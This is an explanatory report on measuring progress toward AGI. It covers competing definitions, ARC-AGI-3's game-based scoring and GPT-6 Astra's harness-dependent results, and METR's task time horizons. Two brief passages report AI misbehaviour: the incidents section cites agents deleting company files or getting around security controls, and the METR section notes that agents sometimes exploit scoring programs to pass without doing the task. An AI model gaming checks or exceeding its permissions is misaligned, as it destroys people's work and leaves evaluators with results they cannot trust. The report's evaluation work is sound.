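# How Close Deployed AI Systems Are to General Intelligence

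## What general intelligence means here, and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with roughly a person's range of mental abilities, in contrast to narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one thing well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. For two decades the term described something nobody had built. Then large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, proved able to handle essays, program code, translation and exam questions without a separate system for each. By 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig were arguing that AGI had already arrived.

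Deployed AI systems now do work for people, and some exchange messages mainly with other software. To tell whether any of them are near general intelligence, it helps to settle first exactly what is being judged.

The owner of a small plumbing firm, for example, might want an AI system to chase unpaid invoices. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text but can't open a mailbox or retrieve yesterday's work on its own. The *harness* is the software around the model. It connects the model to the firm's accounts and email, stores a note that a customer promised to pay on Friday, and gives the model that note on Friday morning. Together they make an *agent*, a system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, such as getting the invoices paid. *Deployment* begins when the owner lets the agent write to real customers. It doesn't include the developer's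 tests of the same agent on invented customers.

Researchers disagree about whether to credit an ability to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, so a history quiz taken with a search engine no longer tests memory. For a question about deployment, though, the whole system is the natural thing to judge, since that is what people use.

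### Four thresholds

Every definition of AGI implies a threshold, the level of ability or effect at which a system would qualify, and the choice of threshold can matter more than anything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data, so definitions do not explain all the disagreement.

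Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the threshold for general intelligence at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten broad abilities, including memory, hearing and speed, and a system has to reach the human standard on all of them. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another; a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would, in their view, have a kind of amnesia. This standard is higher than it sounds, because a full score requires mastery of every dimension tested, which few graduates have. But it is modest in that it compares AI with one educated person rather than with the pooled expertise of every profession.

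François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that any such list of accomplishments misses the point. Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it brings to the task), its experience (the new information it takes in) and how much the task differs from what it has met before. On this definition, two learners who reach the same score, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, are not equally intelligent. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by ARC Prize, which runs tests built on this idea, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Such a system would have to learn tasks that its developers never anticipated, with about as little practice as a person needs. High marks in law or medicine would not be enough evidence, since a developer with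 unlimited training data can produce a skilled system even if it learns inefficiently. This definition helps explain why a system might do very well in an examination and then fail at a simple but unfamiliar game. It is less obvious that employers care about learning efficiency, since software that can do bookkeeping puts an accountant's job at equal risk whether it learned quickly or needed a million ledgers.

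The best-known economic threshold comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted in 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because the systems must work largely by themselves and do better than people, not just as well, across most paid work. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads it to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, which is somewhat stricter than "most". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, accept economic value as a usable measure but object that some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom might prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. OpenAI put less weight on AGI in the new principles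 it published in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the Charter's definition is still the one other writers quote and adapt.

The last threshold is the automation of a single occupation, AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a system that can fully automate AI research and development. Todd, who quotes the group's list of milestones, suggests counting this research as automated when switching off a laboratory's AI would slow progress more than dismissing all its human researchers would. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar category, "Recursive AI", which would carry out the whole research cycle and produce markedly better successors without human input. This threshold is not strictly a test of generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that strategically important systems could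 arrive before or after AGI. It is included because crossing it might lead to AI that improves at a pace no longer limited by the number of human researchers.

These definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skill and touch, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete, including manual labour. ARC Prize's one-line definition does not mention physical ability, and AI research happens mostly on computers. OpenAI's Charter is less clear. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable on any ordinary reading, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI shut its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not intend to include robotics. Being unable to cook in a stranger's kitchen would therefore disqualify an AI system under some readings of the Charter,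 but probably not under any of the other definitions.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Each of the four thresholds is a single cutoff. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, preferred a series of levels, modeled on those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their framework rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They divide generality into just two categories, narrow and general, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In their view, physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI.

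| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourcing, with people doing the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
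| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a level, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it may score much higher on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them "Emerging AGI". They would place the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at the same level. They consider "Competent AGI"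 the closest match to most older definitions, and they place OpenAI's economic threshold two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

A further scale measures autonomy separately from ability. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy workable, but people still choose the level. For example, the plumber may let a very capable agent draft letters but insist on sending them herself.

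The 2023 rating covers chatbots that have since been replaced, and it is a poor guide to the agents now in use. The September 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the old rating. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel interpreted the framework as placing the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging" too. Google DeepMind's March 2026 follow-up, by Burnell and colleagues, profiles only hypothetical systems. None of these papers rates the agents now in use.

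Anyone else applying the ladder would have to fill large gaps. Morris and colleagues offer no set of tests, and they decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating breadth as either "narrow" or "general", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative of five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully, and that the laboratory that wrote the framework, which also builds systems the framework would rate, still controls revisions to it.

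Leaving the share of tasks unspecified matters most for systems that are *jagged*, meaning far better than people at some tasks and clearly worse at others that seem no harder. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. On a mathematics competition called the AIME, they use a human average of 6.24 points, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average ((13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5). On an early set of ARC Prize's visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, beat the human average on both. Two tasks prove little about either model, but they show why jagged systems are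 hard to rate. The paper treats a system's AGI level as the floor of its abilities, with some abilities well above it. A jagged system's worst failings need not affect its level if "most tasks" means 60%, but a single cluster of failings would lower it if "most tasks" means 98%.

### Whether "human-level" has a meaning

All of this assumes a human level to compare with, but *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) denies that one exists. People differ in upbringing, schooling, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or method for combining abilities. Even with an agreed human sample, the paper argues, people would not be general in any formal sense, because human competence fits a particular environment. People are poor at large-scale arithmetic, for example, but good at picking up hints in conversation.

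The published baselines partly support him. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults skilled at the task, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could draft contracts better than 60% of that sample but worse than nearly everyone who drafts contracts for a living. The comparison also depends on tools. A reader of Todd's essay remarks that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software.

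Majumdar's remedy is to make every claim relative to something explicit: a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of success and a budget of time, computing power and tools. Generality then becomes a quantity, the average performance of agent *A* over tasks *τ* drawn from a distribution *μ* within a budget *B*:

G(A; B) = E over τ ~ μ of Π(τ, A; B)

Here E stands for the average and Π for the score on one task. He also gives a stricter version, the score that the agent reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks, which is close to the idea of a floor. A jagged system can do well on the average and badly on the stricter measure. He proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can be enough to stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

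The term can still be useful even if most of this is right. Todd agrees that breadth and depth are both continuous and that any cut-off is arbitrary, but he considers the human level a natural place for one, because a system that can do almost everything a person can do would be less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce. Some cases are also clear even though the boundary is vague. A chess engine is not an AGI, but a system that could take over any desk job, learn it as a new recruit does and hold it for years would be one by nearly everyone's definition.

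That reply works well for systems near the line but less well for jagged ones, which are far above it in some abilities and far below it in others. The remedy for jagged systems is the one Majumdar proposes, which is to state which abilities count and whom the system is being compared with.

### Tests, records of use and incidents

In a controlled test, an examiner sets the tasks and scores the results. Only this kind of evidence allows a fair comparison with people, who can attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A test can also reveal abilities that nobody has found a use for yet. But tests have well-known weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often reach *saturation* within two years of release, meaning that the best systems solve nearly everything and the scores no longer separate them. Test questions also leak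 into training data, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Finally, tests cover only what testers know how to measure. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, social understanding and metacognition, which is a system's ability to recognize its own limits.

Systems may also perform worse for users than they do in tests. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" for its best pictures but thought it perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced such pictures.

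Records of use, such as logs of agents' sessions or figures on what customers pay for, avoid that problem because they come from real work. They can show which tasks people hand over and how long they leave an agent alone, but they are much weaker evidence of ability. A log may record that an agent drafted a contract without recording whether the contract was any good, and people tend to delegate what they already expect to go well, which raises the success rate. A task's absence from the records is just as ambiguous, since a hospital may keep AI away from diagnosis because of liability, whether or not the AI can diagnose. Usage also lags behind ability, as Morris, Altman and colleagues observe of any measure based on economic impact.

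Incidents are events that nobody arranged as a test, such as an agent deleting a company's files or getting around a security control. A single well-documented incident can prove that a system can do something under real conditions, including things no examiner thought to try. It cannot establish how often this happens, because nobody counts the uneventful runs, and it is often hard to find out how much a person steered the system. Dramatic failures also reach the news more easily than routine successes. One mistake does not refute a claim of general intelligence, since people make mistakes too. Morris and colleagues rule out a given level if there is a task that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Showing this requires repeated failure, which usually means following up the incident with a test.

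Results from unreleased models should be considered separately. Morris and colleagues hold that demonstrating the required ability is enough to make a system an AGI, whether or not it is deployed, so on their view the first AGI could exist only inside a laboratory. We could still learn little from it about deployed systems. The version released to customers may be a smaller model, with less computing time for each question, a different harness, and safeguards that block some of the tasks. The laboratory's own specialists may also have chosen the problem and discarded the failed attempts. These differences may be slight, but outsiders cannot check until release. Until someone repeats the result with the released version, it is evidence about what developers can build, and perhaps about what customers will be able to use next year.

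## GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that tests how efficiently a system learns something new. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published two record scores for it, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. François Chollet describes AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do, and whether Astra meets that standard depends partly on which score one accepts.

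Because developers can produce skill with enough practice data, Chollet built his first test, the 2019 puzzle set now called ARC-AGI-1, from tasks that nobody could prepare for. The test-taker saw about three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, worked out the rule and applied it to a new grid. Every task followed a different rule, and none required language or facts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles assumed only "Core Knowledge", such as a sense of objects, simple shapes and small numbers, which children usually have by the age of four.

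Models largely failed at the puzzles until late 2024, when those that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering began to solve them. Some of the later progress may have come from preparation. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the new test, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while working on a puzzle. ARC puzzles use those numbers as color codes, but the prompt did not contain the codes. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It also pointed out that a developer could have a model generate, solve and train on millions of similar puzzles, until the real ones required little new learning.

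### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games use no words, numerals, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

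Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In an invented example, a small square might move when the player presses a key, and coloured bars might shrink when the square touches them. The first ability the player needs is what ARC Prize calls exploration, which means trying things and seeing what happens. The second is modelling, which means turning those observations into rules that predict the next screen. The third is goal-setting, which here means working out that the level probably ends when all the bars are gone. The fourth is planning and execution, which means choosing a series of moves to remove the bars and changing it when something unexpected happens.

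ARC Prize took precautions against models completing levels by luck or by having practiced the games beforehand. Beyond the introductory levels, random play should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the companies keep no data. It reserves the last 55 for a competition.

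ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games in San Francisco, paying them roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They got the same brief instructions as the models and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved one public game, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Its figures for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90% is too generous, though ARC Prize's 30-minute limit on each attempt probably held some people back.

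### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people take. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their action counts and uses the middle one as the baseline, *h*. If the AI completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% and not 50%. The ceiling of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in the paper applies the ceiling before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a study that uses the official scoring program, has the version above.)

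Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the AI completes the first *k*, the game score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose five people complete level 4 of a five-level game, in 22, 26, 30, 41 and 58 actions. The baseline is 30. An AI that takes 40 actions scores (30 / 40)² = 0.5625, or about 56%, for the level. Level 4 has a weight of 4 out of a total of 15, so it contributes 0.5625 × 4/15 = 0.15 to the game score. Matching the baseline would have contributed 0.27. If the AI never completes level 5, its score for the game can't exceed 10/15, or 67%.

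A forum critic, momom2, objects that this method guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, and the ceiling hides most of any advantage an AI has over people. Both points are fair, but they make a high AI score more impressive, because the AI is compared with a typical successful player, not a typical person.

A more serious limitation is that only actions affect the score, so an AI can generate thousands of words of reasoning between two key presses without penalty.

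### Astra's results

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal connection to the game and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations ("compaction") so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

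| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

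Each score comes from a single run, under ARC Prize's testing policy, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. More effort generally raised scores a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly changed them with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with effort set to none than to low, which ARC Prize does not explain.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more trial and error than people.

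The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

In one game, Astra had to adjust coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls, and it developed a shorthand for them in its notes. "14+=(59,11)" recorded the position of the control that performs one operation on the colour-14 mechanism, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three changes in order. In another game, a note recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. The notes are good evidence of modelling because they describe how the game works and don't merely list past moves.

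ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize excludes these results from its comparison with humans because the people it tested had no such tools.

### Did the harness earn the score?

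TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% score came largely from the harness, the software around the model. The same model scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also criticises the comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* prints the two figures side by side and mentions the changed settings in a footnote. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

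The case for the higher score starts with the information that the Standard harness discards. In July, ARC Prize's official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's analysis. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A person playing this way would forget what they had been thinking after every key press and have to start again from a notebook. ARC Prize's human players had no notebook, but they could remember their recent reasoning.

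OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one public game with preserved reasoning and compaction. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got beyond the first level. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had solved it.

Some press coverage overstated how much the Provider Adapter helps Astra. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) reported that the harness let Astra retain information from one attempt to the next, which suggests that it could practise a game and then try again. ARC Prize's wording is "between requests". A request is a single call to the model, and one game requires many. Earlier in the article, Infobae says "between one step and another", which is closer to ARC Prize's description. ARC Prize does not explicitly say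 that the harness clears its memory between games, but its description does not mention repeated attempts.

Scores achieved with harnesses warrant suspicion because they may not carry over to other games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. Chollet's rule, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, excludes harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter is allowed under this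 rule because it gives the model no hints about the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also suggest that the harness was not the main reason for Astra's high score. In OpenAI's own tests, two memory features, preserved reasoning and compaction, raised the older Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the same features, Astra scored 99.9%.

It is less clear why the Provider Adapter helps so much. With reasoning effort set to none, it raises Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though there should be little reasoning to preserve, so preserved reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Compaction may account for much of the gain, because the model keeps the substance of its early discoveries, but ARC Prize gives no separate results for the two features.

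The 99.9% score is the better figure for judging deployed systems, because developers who buy access to Astra can switch on both features and few would leave them off for a long task. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and the lower score does reveal a weakness in Astra's ability to decide what to write down when its notes are all it will have later. A bookkeeper who hands over to a colleague for a month needs that ability, and so does an agent on any job too long for its memory.

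### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At the launch in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the maximum score from 100% to 115%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns against comparing scores from before and after that change, which also came with new versions of 15 games. However, ARC Prize estimates that the new scoring added only about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the later gains.

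| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | Official, minimal |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Official, minimal |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | Official, minimal |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's, with both memory features |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
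| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.4% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% | Not stated |

The autumn scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harnesses. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) identifies the harness used for GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score. The safest basis for judging the speed of change is the first four rows, which show a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. Even in those rows, scores from different companies are not perfectly comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older connection that lacked features Claude already had.

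Only the strongest models score high on ARC-AGI-3 so far. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on the older puzzles is evidently not enough to do well on the games. Specialised systems haven't caught up with the strongest models either. According to Faisal, the winner of the 2026 competition for open-source programs scored 72.56%.

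The rapid rise may have occurred because the models became much better at learning, because developers trained them on many similar games, or both. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the danger of such training. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping the test games private and making them unlike the public ones, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

The ARC-AGI-3 score captures only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it counts only actions within the game, while his definition takes account of everything a learner has experienced. A system that has practised on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen any, if both take the same number of moves. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remained tied to the knowledge in a model's training data. The games require hardly any specialised knowledge,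 so Astra's success is some evidence against that view, unless Astra gained the knowledge it needed by practising on similar games.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The paper states that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on games it has never seen. Astra met this standard with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". According to TNW, OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

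ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, just as efficiently, and 55 games in a single format are a small sample of human skills. The games also follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has fully worked out. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

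ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a moving target, so a sceptic could argue that it will always find another test. A test of this kind is more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. In March, the scores were strong evidence that the leading models could not learn unfamiliar games as people do. That evidence no longer applies to the best systems, at least for games of this length. ARC Prize designed the games for sessions of about 20 minutes, and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, whereas learning an occupation takes months or years.

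## METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of how AI agents handle tasks longer than the ARC-AGI-3 games comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in return for help testing their models. Investors as well as researchers now follow its chart of "time horizons".

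A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here is the time the task takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how long people let agents run in real use.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

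Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

To find out how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are asked to work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If no human attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates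 the time.

METR then puts the model in a harness and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the resulting agent on every test task, usually six or eight times, and counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs, because agents sometimes exploit the scoring program to pass without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task:

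p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers an agent's odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable.

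Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### Claude Opus 4.6 at higher success rates

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, puts the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. These two horizons determine the slope, *β*. At 80%, (1/p − 1) is 1/4, so 70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes *β* about 0.6. The formula then gives horizons of about 18 minutes at 90%, 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%.

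In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he said had always been the main problem with generative AI. He wrote in May 2026, just after METR estimated roughly 16 hours for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Some readers worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, which he called a low bar, and that plenty of room remained at 80% and even more at 95%.

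The arithmetic for Opus 4.6 supports him. An employer who needs work to be right 19 times out of 20, and who can't check it, should treat the model as suited to jobs that take a person minutes, even though its headline figure is 12 hours.

A model can still be useful on tasks near its 50% horizon, because its failures are not spread evenly across them. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can get a success rate much higher than 50%. A programmer who can easily test the results can also discard the failures.

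People also fail some tasks. METR excludes failed human attempts when it calculates task times, so its chart doesn't show how often a professional would finish a 12-hour task. It cites research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. A person's time horizon at 99% reliability might therefore be very short.

METR finds very similar upward trends in horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels. Metavert gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. The 80% figure is about 2.7 times Opus 4.6's. By the same arithmetic as before, Mythos's 95% horizon would be about 27 minutes, up from 5 minutes.

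These 95% figures deserve little trust, though. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. Those failures make METR's fitted curve flatter, which lowers the horizon at 80% or 95% and raises it at 50%. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. From those two horizons, the formula gives a 95% horizon of more than 20 minutes, about four times the original figure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

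### The trend and its revisions

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models, starting with the one that powered the original ChatGPT.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
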